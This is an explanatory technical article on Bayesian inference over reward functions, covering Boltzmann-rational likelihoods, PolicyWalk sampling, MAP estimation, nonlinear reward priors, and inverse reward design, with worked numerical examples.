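# Bayesian inference over reward function parameters from observed performance

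## What is inferred, from what evidence, and why planning is needed

Bayesian inference over reward function parameters is a family of methods for working out what an artificial agent should aim at. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns behaviour that earns a high numerical score. Somebody normally writes the scoring rule, called the reward function, in advance. These methods instead treat the reward function as unknown, assign probabilities to a range of possible ones, and update those probabilities with evidence about what a person does, what a designer accepted or how well a trained system performed.

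The reward function is left open because people often write reward functions that miss what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a boat in a racing video game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the Bayesian approach to Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. In 1998, Russell also named the wider problem of recovering a reward from behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning". Control engineers had studied nearly the same problem since the 1960s. Economists have studied it too. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that they observe workers choosing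 between job offers and try to recover what the workers value.

### A decision problem with the reward missing

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Here everything except the reward function is known. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the process without its reward function as MDP\R, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a world model.

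When a woman cycles to work, for example, her states are the junctions she passes, together with any relevant conditions there, such as rain. Her actions are the turns. Features are the measurable aspects of a ride that she might care about: minutes on the road, minutes in heavy traffic and metres climbed. The reward weights w determine how much each feature matters to her. The reward of a ride is the weighted sum w·φ, where φ is the ride's feature counts, meaning its totals of each feature.

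Suppose her weights are −1 for each minute, a further −2 for each minute in traffic and −0.1 for each metre of climbing. The main road takes 20 minutes, 5 of them in traffic, and climbs 30 metres, so its total is −20 − 10 − 3 = −33. The towpath takes 26 minutes, has no traffic and climbs 10 metres, so its total is −26 − 1 = −27. These totals are the returns of the two rides, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. Her policy is her rule for which way to turn at each junction in each kind of weather. The Q-value of turning onto the towpath at the bridge is her expected return if she makes that turn and then chooses the best route by her weights.

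An observer who does not know the weights can learn something about them from one ride. If each minute of traffic reduced her reward by only 0.5, the main road would total −25.5 and be a better choice than the towpath. With the other two weights held fixed, the towpath is better only if each minute of traffic reduces her reward by more than 0.8. Seeing her take the towpath is therefore evidence against every value below 0.8.

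### Four steps, four kinds of evidence

The Bayesian version of this reasoning runs as follows.

1. Sample a candidate set of reward weights w, either from the prior or by changing the previous candidate a little.
2. Plan with it. A planner is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour; run one, and obtain the behaviour or the Q-values that follow from w.
3. Compare the result with the evidence, by computing how probable the evidence would be if w were right.
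4. Reweigh: raise or lower the probability of w accordingly, then try another candidate.

The evidence may be an expert's actions, such as the turns the cyclist takes, or a choice between two finished behaviours, such as when she picks one of two routes on a map. It may also be a reward function that a designer wrote and kept after seeing the behaviour it led to, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as an observation about the true reward. Or it may be the score that a policy trained on w gets when tested.

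Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons and designed rewards can all be described as a person choosing from a set of options, each corresponding to some behaviour of the robot. A comparison offers two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories (complete runs of states and actions) that the person could have shown. Nobody writes down the set of possible demonstrations, so the modeller can get it wrong and infer the reward less accurately. Switching a robot off is also a choice of this kind, because the person could have let it continue.

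Measured scores are a different kind of evidence because they don't come from anyone's choices. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) trained a system that answers questions about tables by writing small programs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Some programs are right by accident. If the question is which nation won the most silver medals, a program that looks up the most gold medals may also return the USA. Agarwal and colleagues added an auxiliary reward, a weighted sum of features of the program, and judged the weights by how well a policy trained with them did on held-out questions. *PRISM* (2026) applies the same idea to two-armed robots. The robot runs a full episode with candidate cost weights, and the result updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how performance depends on the weights. This model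 gives a posterior over the score that untried weights would earn. There is no hidden true reward, so it would be a mistake to read the best-scoring weights as somebody's preferences.

### From a choice to a probability

Step three needs a rule for how probable an action is under a candidate reward. A rule on which people always take the best action would be brittle, because a single slip would send the probability of the correct reward to zero. Most work in this area uses the Boltzmann-rational model instead. In state s, a person with reward weights w takes action a with probability

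P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; w)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. That sum is the normalising constant, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit each observed choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every alternative.

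Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person settles for good enough. Among all the ways of choosing that come within a given margin of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann rule is the most random. Economists derive the same rule by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a random shock the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, this model predicts exactly the same choices as one in which the agent earns a bonus for varied behaviour, so no record of choices could distinguish the two models.

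Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior. Writing D for the evidence,

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

For a series of actions, P(D | w) is the product of the individual action probabilities, assuming each choice depends only on the Q-values in the person's current state.

Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right 0 under reward A, the values are reversed under reward B, β is 1, and the prior is even. One left choice has probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731 under A and 0.269 under B, so observing it moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. After three left choices the odds are e³, about 20 to 1, and A has posterior probability 0.95.

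That result depends heavily on the assumed β and prior. With β = 0.1, the same three choices give A a posterior probability of 0.57. With β = 1 but a prior of only 1 in 100 for A, they give it 0.17. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves all the action probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. The modeller therefore has to fix the scale of either the rewards or β beforehand.

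### Where planning comes in

In that example the Q-values were simply the rewards, because nothing happened after the choice. Usually something does, and then the two are linked by the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. Each Q-value therefore depends on others, so they have to be solved for together. This takes repeated sweeps through the states (value iteration) or, in larger problems, a full reinforcement learning run.

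Suppose the right-hand door leads to a second room. Candidate rewards C and D both give 1 for going left and 0 for going right, but the second room is worth 0 under C and 2 under D. With γ = 0.9, going right has a Q-value of 0 under C and 1.8 under D, so a person with β = 1 goes right with probability 0.27 under C and 0.69 under D. One step to the right therefore favours D by about 2.6 to 1, even though C and D give that step the same reward and the person has not yet reached the second room. Comparing immediate rewards would miss this evidence, so the observer has to work out where the step leads and how much being there is worth.

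The uncertainty is about rewards, but the likelihood needs Q-values, so the decision problem must be solved again for each candidate reward function. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single inference may require this thousands of times. The amount of planning depends on the evidence. It increases when the evidence is a designed reward function, because the normalising constant then runs over all the reward functions the designer could have written, and each needs its own planning run. Comparing two finished behaviours requires little planning, since the likelihood needs only their feature counts.

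### Why one best-fitting reward is not enough

Many reward functions can fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so a search for the single best fit, though simpler than Bayesian inference, has no unique answer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*).

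Several plausible reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which introduced the first sampling algorithm for the problem, describes an expert who keeps returning to one state out of four. Moving on from that state leads back to it with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The expert may want to be in that state, or may be using it to reach one of the other two. All three explanations fit the behaviour, but they imply different behaviour if the environment changes. If the route to one of those two states closes, an agent that wants the first state should carry on as before, while an agent that wants the state now cut off should look for another route.

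The Boltzmann-rational likelihood removes part of the ambiguity. In the left-or-right example, zero reward makes both actions equally likely, so three left choices have probability 0.125 under zero reward, compared with 0.39 under A and 0.02 under B. With an even prior over the three, the posterior probabilities are 0.73 for A, 0.23 for zero reward and 0.04 for B. A few more left choices would make zero reward very unlikely.

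Other ambiguities remain no matter how much data there is. If left is worth 11 and right is worth 10, every choice has exactly the probability it had under A. The same thing happens in longer problems if, for any function Φ of the state, we add Φ(s) to the reward for acting in state s and subtract γ times the expected Φ of the next state. Every Q-value in state s then rises by Φ(s), which cancels between the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula. In the cyclist's case (γ = 1 again), charging her 5 points for riding onto the bridge and refunding them when she rides off changes her reward function but not her riding. Kang proves the result for a closely related model in which the person's later choices are noisy too. Kang also reports the converse, established by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that in a fixed environment two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they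 differ by a term of this kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments to narrow the possible rewards further.

When the evidence cannot distinguish between several reward functions, the posterior correctly preserves their relative probabilities from the prior. A planner can use this remaining uncertainty to act cautiously where the plausible reward functions disagree, or to request another demonstration there. It can do neither with only a point estimate. Even so, the large deployments of inverse reinforcement learning that Bajgar and colleagues (2026) list, including route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic, generally learn a point estimate because it takes much less computation.

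### Sampling from the posterior

Six weights with ten possible values each make a million candidates, and checking them all would take a million planning runs. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) concentrates the effort on the probable ones. *A simple introduction to Markov Chain Monte–Carlo sampling* (van Ravenzwaaij, Cassey and Brown, 2016) describes a simple version. The sampler starts from a guess, changes it slightly at random and compares the height of the posterior at the new and old points. If the new point is higher, the sampler moves there. If it is lower, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the old, so it moves to a point a fifth as high one time in five. Otherwise it stays put and counts the old point again. One discards the early points, and the rest are a sample from the posterior.

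Only ratios of posterior probabilities matter, so P(D), which is hard to compute, cancels. The sum over actions inside the likelihood remains because it changes with w.

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues illustrate Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling by estimating an average test score near 100. Their 500-step chain needs about 300 steps to converge when it starts from a guess of 650. Each step takes almost no computation. When inferring rewards, however, every new proposal requires planning before the sampler can compare its posterior density with that of the current sample, including proposals that are rejected and early ones that are later discarded.

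## 2007 to 2012: the first posteriors over reward functions

The first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning returned a single reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started from the fact that an expert's policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the expert's action. If each state has its own reward, this condition becomes a set of linear inequalities in those rewards. Many reward functions satisfy all of them, so Ng and Russell picked one that left a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best. They also penalised large rewards, which favours simple reward functions, according to The Gradient. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds this reward function efficiently.

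Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out two weaknesses of the linear program. It needs a good estimate of the expert's policy, which is hard to get if the expert rarely visits some states. In some environments, every action also has an equally good alternative, so there is no gap in value to widen.

Ramachandran and Amir inferred a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. Their method can learn from a few observed actions, even if some are mistakes, and can use prior knowledge about the task and combine evidence from several experts.

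### The likelihood and the priors

Ramachandran and Amir gave each of the N states its own reward, so the weights w are a list of N numbers. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. The probability of the observed actions is then

P(D | w) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; w)),

where the sum runs over the observed state-action pairs and Z is "the appropriate normalizing constant". The formula does not show that Z depends on w, an omission that causes trouble later in the paper.

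They suggested several priors for the reward r of a state:

- A uniform prior makes every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely. It suits a modeller who knows only the range.
- Gaussian and Laplacian priors, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) and exp(−|r|/2σ), suit problems where most states have negligible rewards. The Laplacian has a sharper peak at zero and leaves more room for a few large values.
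- A Beta prior, proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) with x = r/Rmax, puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range. It suits planning problems with a few valuable goal states.
- An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, is proportional to exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s)), where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. With J negative, neighbours tend to have similar rewards.

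Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used the Ising prior for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon. Once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked, so two states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir stated that, with a Laplacian prior, the maximum of the posterior is the reward function that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns, provided the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. They preferred the posterior mean because the posterior typically has several peaks and the mean minimises the expected squared error.

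### PolicyWalk

To estimate that mean they introduced PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler that moves between candidate rewards on a grid with spacing δ.

1. Pick a random grid point w.
2. Find the optimal policy π for w by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to any action that improves on it.
3. Pick a neighbouring grid point w̃ at random. It differs from w by δ in the reward of one state.
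4. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new rewards w̃.
5. Check whether any action in any state now beats the one that π prescribes.
6. If so, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy π̃. Move to w̃ and π̃ with probability min(1, P(w̃, π̃)/P(w, π)), where P is the posterior density.
7. If not, keep π and move to w̃ with probability min(1, P(w̃, π)/P(w, π)).
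8. Return to line 3. After enough rounds, output the current w.

Lines 4 and 5 save computation. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so evaluating the old policy under new rewards is much faster than planning from scratch. If the old policy passes the check, its Q-values are also the optimal ones used in the likelihood.

In the earlier two-room example (γ = 0.9), going left was worth 1 and going right 1.8, because the second room was worth 2. If the sampler proposes 1.5 for the second room, going right is still worth 1.35, so the optimal policy doesn't change. If it proposes 1, going right is worth only 0.9, and the sampler has to recompute the policy. But the new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

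PolicyWalk is still used for small problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to decide which demonstrations to request, but replaced its random one-state moves with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to guide its moves. Bajgar and colleagues, who built a faster sampler on PolicyWalk in 2024, note that the original method works only in small problems with finitely many states.

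### Acting on the mean reward

Acting on a posterior over reward functions requires a rule for choosing a policy. Ramachandran and Amir gave a short proof that the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

1. Fix a policy π and a starting state. Let φ(π) be its expected feature counts: here, how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. These depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward.
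2. The expected return of π under weights w is w·φ(π).
3. Average this over the posterior. Because φ(π) is fixed, E[w·φ(π)] = E[w]·φ(π).
4. The right-hand side is the return π would earn if the mean reward were the true one. Ranking policies by expected return under the posterior therefore gives the same order as ranking them by return under the mean reward, and the same policy comes first.

Planning once with the mean reward replaces searching for a policy that does well on average across thousands of sampled rewards. The resulting policy also minimises the expected sum of losses over states, where a state's loss is the shortfall from what an agent who knew the true reward would earn. Ramachandran and Amir claim this for other ways of combining the states' losses too, but the argument covers only sums. If only the worst state's loss counts, the expected loss depends on whether losses in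 different states occur under the same candidate reward, and the mean lacks that information.

The mean also discards the spread of the posterior. Suppose the demonstrations provide no information about a shortcut, and the posterior gives equal probability to its being worth +10 and −10. The alternative route is known to be worth −0.1. The mean-reward policy takes the shortcut, as it would if the shortcut were known to be worth 0. That choice is right for someone who cares only about the average, but avoiding a disaster requires the full posterior, which later work on worst-case planning uses. The theorem also assumes that the posterior is final, so it doesn't account for the value of asking the expert about the shortcut first.

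### The convergence theorem and the missing normaliser

Samplers of this kind can take impractically long to produce samples that no longer depend on the starting point. Ramachandran and Amir give a theorem that PolicyWalk avoids this problem if the prior is uniform and Rmax is at most of order 1/N. The sampler then comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. For N = 1,000 states, that is on the order of a million steps, ignoring constants.

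The proof relies on a 1993 result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a grid. These walks converge quickly if the log density is not too steep and is nearly concave, so that any dips between its peaks are shallow. Ramachandran and Amir take the log density to be β Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; w). The Q-values of any fixed policy give a linear function that lies below this log density. With rewards of order 1/N, the two differ by at most a constant, so the dips are no deeper than that constant.

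However, this log density omits Z. The proof treats Z as a constant that cancels when the sampler compares two candidates. P(D) cancels in that comparison, but Z does not, because it changes with w.

In the left-or-right example, adding 5 to the values of both actions under reward A leaves the normalised likelihood unchanged, as before. Without the normaliser, each observation multiplies the score of the inflated reward function by an extra e⁵, so three observations multiply it by an extra e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. In a longer problem with γ = 0.9, adding 0.5 to the reward of every state has the same effect. Raising any reward can only raise the Q-values, so with a uniform prior the unnormalised posterior is highest when every state has the maximum reward. Every policy is optimal under that reward function, which is the degenerate answer that Ng and Russell had tried to exclude.

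Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that one can ignore the normaliser only when it is the same for every candidate reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, this requires the feature counts of all possible behaviours to form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice. In their example, a robot must learn whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically, and the person demonstrates horizontal. With β = 1, the unnormalised scores favour vertical by about 31 to 1, because the "vertical" reward function gives higher values overall. The normalised likelihood favours horizontal by about 19 to 1. When ten people corrected a robot arm on three tasks, a sampler that accounts for the normaliser recovered the intended rewards more accurately than one that ignores it.

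The 2007 theorem still holds when Z is restored, because with rewards of order 1/N and about N observations, the normalised log-likelihood also varies by at most a constant. But the evidence can then change the relative probability of two candidates by only a bounded factor, so the theorem guarantees fast convergence to a posterior that is still fairly close to the uniform prior. It has little bearing on posteriors that plentiful evidence has sharpened.

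Two other parts of the paper obscure this limitation. First, the proof uses N for both the number of states and the number of observations. With many more observations than states, the permitted depth of the dips grows, and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with that depth. Second, Ramachandran and Amir call the limit on Rmax harmless because one can scale the rewards back up after computing the mean. Scaling doesn't change the optimal policy, but shrinking the rewards with β fixed makes the expert look more random, and raising β to compensate undoes the bound.

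### Tests on random problems

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk, with a uniform prior, on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy. The other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task required. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. In the adventure games, the Ising prior gave more accurate rewards than the uniform or Gaussian priors.

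They also checked the posterior on a problem with 16 states. They generated many reward functions, kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and compared these with PolicyWalk's samples. Scatter plots of the rewards of two states looked very similar in the two sets. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the sampler finds the right distribution, though the comparison was made by eye and covered only two of the 16 rewards.

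In a later comparison, reported in a draft of *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2007 model did not on average improve on the demonstrator and was often significantly worse. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested it on 100 randomly generated abstract decision problems and 100 randomly generated mazes, using a different sampler and starting from Ng and Russell's solution. In the published version, they add that it made only a small but consistent improvement on the reward it started from. They call its exponential likelihood "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. The acceptance rule they give for it compares exponentials without normalising them, which may explain part of the poor result.

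### An expert of unknown skill

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis proposed a joint prior over rewards and policies instead. It assigns probabilities to reward functions and then, for each one, to the policies a person with that reward might follow. The posterior for a reward function averages over those policies. The modeller has to state how skilled the person might be, but can do so without the Boltzmann rule, for example by limiting how far the policy falls short of optimal.

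In their experiments they kept the Boltzmann rule, properly normalised, but treated β as unknown. The sampler draws a reward function from its prior and β from a gamma distribution, computes the policy they imply, and accepts or rejects the pair according to how well that policy predicts the observed actions. A second version also infers the sequence of rewards the demonstrator received.

With the first version, the learned policy earned more reward than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. It could do so because the learner treats some actions as errors and does not copy them. The second version only roughly matched the demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule, so these results show what the method can do when its model of the demonstrator is correct.

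The richer model did not reduce the amount of planning. The sampler draws each candidate afresh from the prior, so it cannot start planning from the previous policy as PolicyWalk does. Each run used 10,000 samples.

### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by searching for the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They also objected in principle to using the posterior mean, giving an example with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the optimal policy always tries to move right.

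Choi and Kim gave the learner the optimal action in every state and had it infer only the rewards of the two end states, each between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward contradicted the demonstration by staying in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it took the wrong action in the two leftmost states. The most probable reward gave the right policy under both priors.

The mean-reward theorem still holds here, because the demonstration leaves a broad posterior that includes many reward functions under which the expert's actions are mistakes, and the mean-reward policy does best on average across all of them. The version with Gaussian priors also favours the peak before any demonstration is observed. Choi and Kim centred the priors on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but truncating them at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54 while leaving their peaks at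 the true values. The uniform version is the fairer test, and the mean still fails to reproduce the demonstrated policy there.

"MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Choi and Kim, 2011) finds the peak of the posterior by gradient ascent, using a likelihood with the correct normaliser. It proves that optimal Q-values are differentiable almost everywhere. The algorithm also extends PolicyWalk's shortcut for avoiding re-planning. Each policy is optimal for a region of reward functions, bounded by Ng and Russell's inequalities. The algorithm stores every policy it has computed with its region, and re-plans only when it reaches a reward outside all of these regions. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

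Choi and Kim compared the most probable reward with the posterior mean on grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, using between 36 and 1,024 reward weights. They report no sampling results for the two largest sets, 576 and 1,024 weights. On the four smaller sets, with the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward gave more accurate weights and a better policy than the mean. They call the most probable reward consistently better, but with a uniform prior the mean gave more accurate weights in all four cases and a better policy in one.

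A simulated car race with 3,150 states and five weights gave clearer support. An expert who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps on average. The policy from the most probable reward took 25 steps and the policy from the posterior mean took 33, because the mean overstated the value of speed relative to finishing.

Choi and Kim also showed that several earlier methods, including Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, amount to finding the peak of some posterior, so they too produce a single reward function.

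### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Weighted sums of features cannot express some simple preferences. A driver may like speed except near a police car, so the reward for speed depends on another feature. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) modelled the reward as a smooth function of the features, using a Gaussian process as the prior, so that states with similar features get similar rewards. The method also learns how much weight to give each feature when measuring similarity, so it can ignore irrelevant ones.

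A Gaussian process is normally fitted to observed outputs, but here the rewards are hidden and only actions are visible. Levine and colleagues therefore searched for the reward values, at a chosen set of points, that best balanced smoothness against the probability of the demonstrations. They used a subset of states as these points to keep the Gaussian process computation manageable, since it grows with the cube of the number of points. Evaluating each candidate reward function still requires computing its value function. The search returns only the most probable rewards, without a measure of their uncertainty.

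One test used a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. The reward was positive near two particular colours together, negative near the first alone and zero elsewhere. From 16 or more short demonstrations, the method learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids. In a driving simulator with the police rule, it outperformed earlier methods most on new stretches of road, which suggests that it had found the right features. It also did well with human demonstrations. Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for methods that learn rewards as weighted sums of features, and expect simpler methods to do about as well when suitable features are already available.

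### Staying near the demonstrations

In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Michini and How (2012) kept PolicyWalk but stopped it from spending time on states about which the demonstrations give little information. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini (2013) describes the problem on a 15-by-15 grid divided into five rooms, some of which the demonstrations never enter. Changing a reward in those rooms hardly affects the likelihood, so the sampler accepts almost every proposed change and the rewards there drift, even though each proposal requires a planning run.

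The modified sampler scores every state by its similarity to the states in the demonstrations. It picks a state at random and proposes a new reward for it with a probability equal to that score, so states far from the demonstrations mostly keep the most probable value under the prior. The sampler also adds a cooling schedule, which raises the ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that starts at 25 and increases. At the starting power, a proposal 0.9 times as probable as the current point has about a 7 per cent chance of being accepted, compared with 90 per cent under PolicyWalk.

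With 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, the original sampler took roughly 600 iterations to converge, and the final policy disagreed with about 500 of the 5,000 demonstrated actions. Cooling alone made convergence about three times faster. Adding the similarity score made it about ten times faster and halved the disagreements to about 250, which is about as few as one could expect because the simulated expert acted at random 5 per cent of the time. A narrower definition of similarity sped up convergence further but left more disagreements.

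Both changes discard information about uncertainty. Cooling concentrates the samples around the peaks, so they no longer represent the posterior. The similarity score holds rewards nearly fixed in the unvisited rooms, where the demonstrations leave the most doubt. An agent that used the spread of these samples to decide where to be careful would be least careful in those rooms.

Michini and How's second paper from the same year, *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took planning out of the sampling loop. They assumed that a demonstrator pursues a series of subgoals, each with a reward at a single state, and that every subgoal is one of the states the demonstrator visited. This leaves so few candidate rewards that the algorithm can plan for each one once, in advance. The sampler then only has to assign observed actions to subgoals and infer the number of subgoals.

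On a grid of 400 states, the new method took 15.3 seconds to prepare and 0.21 seconds per iteration. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 0.56 seconds to prepare but 3.27 seconds per iteration, so the new method had used less total time by the fifth iteration. It also handled a demonstrator who visited several places and returned to the start, while methods that looked for a single reward function failed. When the true reward was a weighted sum of features, the new method predicted the demonstrated actions about as well as those methods. But a list of subgoals cannot represent how much extra distance the cyclist would accept to avoid a minute of traffic.

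## 2017: the designer's reward function treated as evidence

The methods of 2007 to 2012 learn from demonstrations, but many engineers write a reward function instead. They watch what the system does with it in a few test cases, adjust the weights, and stop when the behaviour looks right. The final reward function is evidence about what they want. Using it as evidence requires a model of how people arrive at reward functions, and that model needs a standard for calling one reward function better than another.

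### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied such a standard while studying why evolution gave animals the drives they have. They distinguish between an agent's reward, which it learns from, and its fitness, which is a score for its whole life. Given an agent, a set of possible reward functions and a distribution over the environments it might face, the best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. The definition doesn't require that reward function to resemble fitness.

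In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal that lived for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. The animal gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry animal −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. It led to more fitness than any reward function that depended on hunger alone, although only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that rewards vary in how directly the behaviour they encourage contributes to evolutionary success.

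Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopted this framework but changed why the two scores differ. In the hunger experiment, a well-chosen reward makes up for the learner's limits, whereas in *Inverse Reward Design* the designer's reward function differs from what she wants because she makes mistakes.

The reward design problem has four parts: the true reward, a model of the training environment, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and an agent model, which predicts how the robot will behave with each proxy. The designer's task is to pick the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most true reward in the training environment.

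### From a proxy to a posterior

In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that gives higher reward for shorter routes and for dirt over grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises that function may drive into it.

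Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the designer's proxy, given the training environment, the set of possible proxies and the agent model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve it by assuming that the designer is more likely to write a proxy whose training behaviour scores higher under the true reward.

Write v for the weights of the proxy, and φ(v) for the expected feature counts when the robot plans with v in the training environment. If the true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w·φ(v), and the probability that the designer writes v is

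P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(v′)),

where the sum runs over every proxy v′ that she could have written. (For continuous weights it becomes an integral.) This is the Boltzmann rule again, but the options are now reward functions, and β expresses how good the designer is at reward design. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the formula, Z(w) accounts for the designer's alternatives by measuring how well she could have done with other proxies if w were what she wanted.

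*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the system also asks the designer questions, notes that the true reward can come from a different space than the proxies, as long as that space has a prior and one can at least approximate the posterior. For example, Alice may want the robot to avoid lava even if she has no way to write down a penalty for it.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward is g × grass cells + l × lava cells − steps. Three candidates for (g, l) have equal prior probability, and they are also the only proxies Alice could write. β is 1. In the training environment, the robot can take path P, with 6 steps and no grass, or path Q, with 4 steps and 3 grass cells. For simplicity, it always takes the path with the higher reward. Alice writes w1 as the proxy.

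| Candidate | Grass (g) | Lava (l) | Value of P | Value of Q | Chance that Alice writes w1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −7 | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| w2 | −1 | −10 | −6 | −7 | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| w3 | +1 | 0 | −6 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

A robot given w1 or w2 takes P, and a robot given w3 takes Q. If w1 is the true reward, Alice's chance of writing w1 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.422. If w3 is the true reward, her chance of writing w1 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹) = 0.007, because writing w3 would lead the robot to take a path worth −1.

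Path P is worth −6 under every candidate, so the numerator is the same in all three rows, and only the normalising constant Z(w) makes the posterior differ from the prior.

w1 and w2 stay tied at any value of β because the training environment has no lava, so only the prior can separate them. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the posterior of w3 to 0.285, and raising β moves that posterior towards zero.

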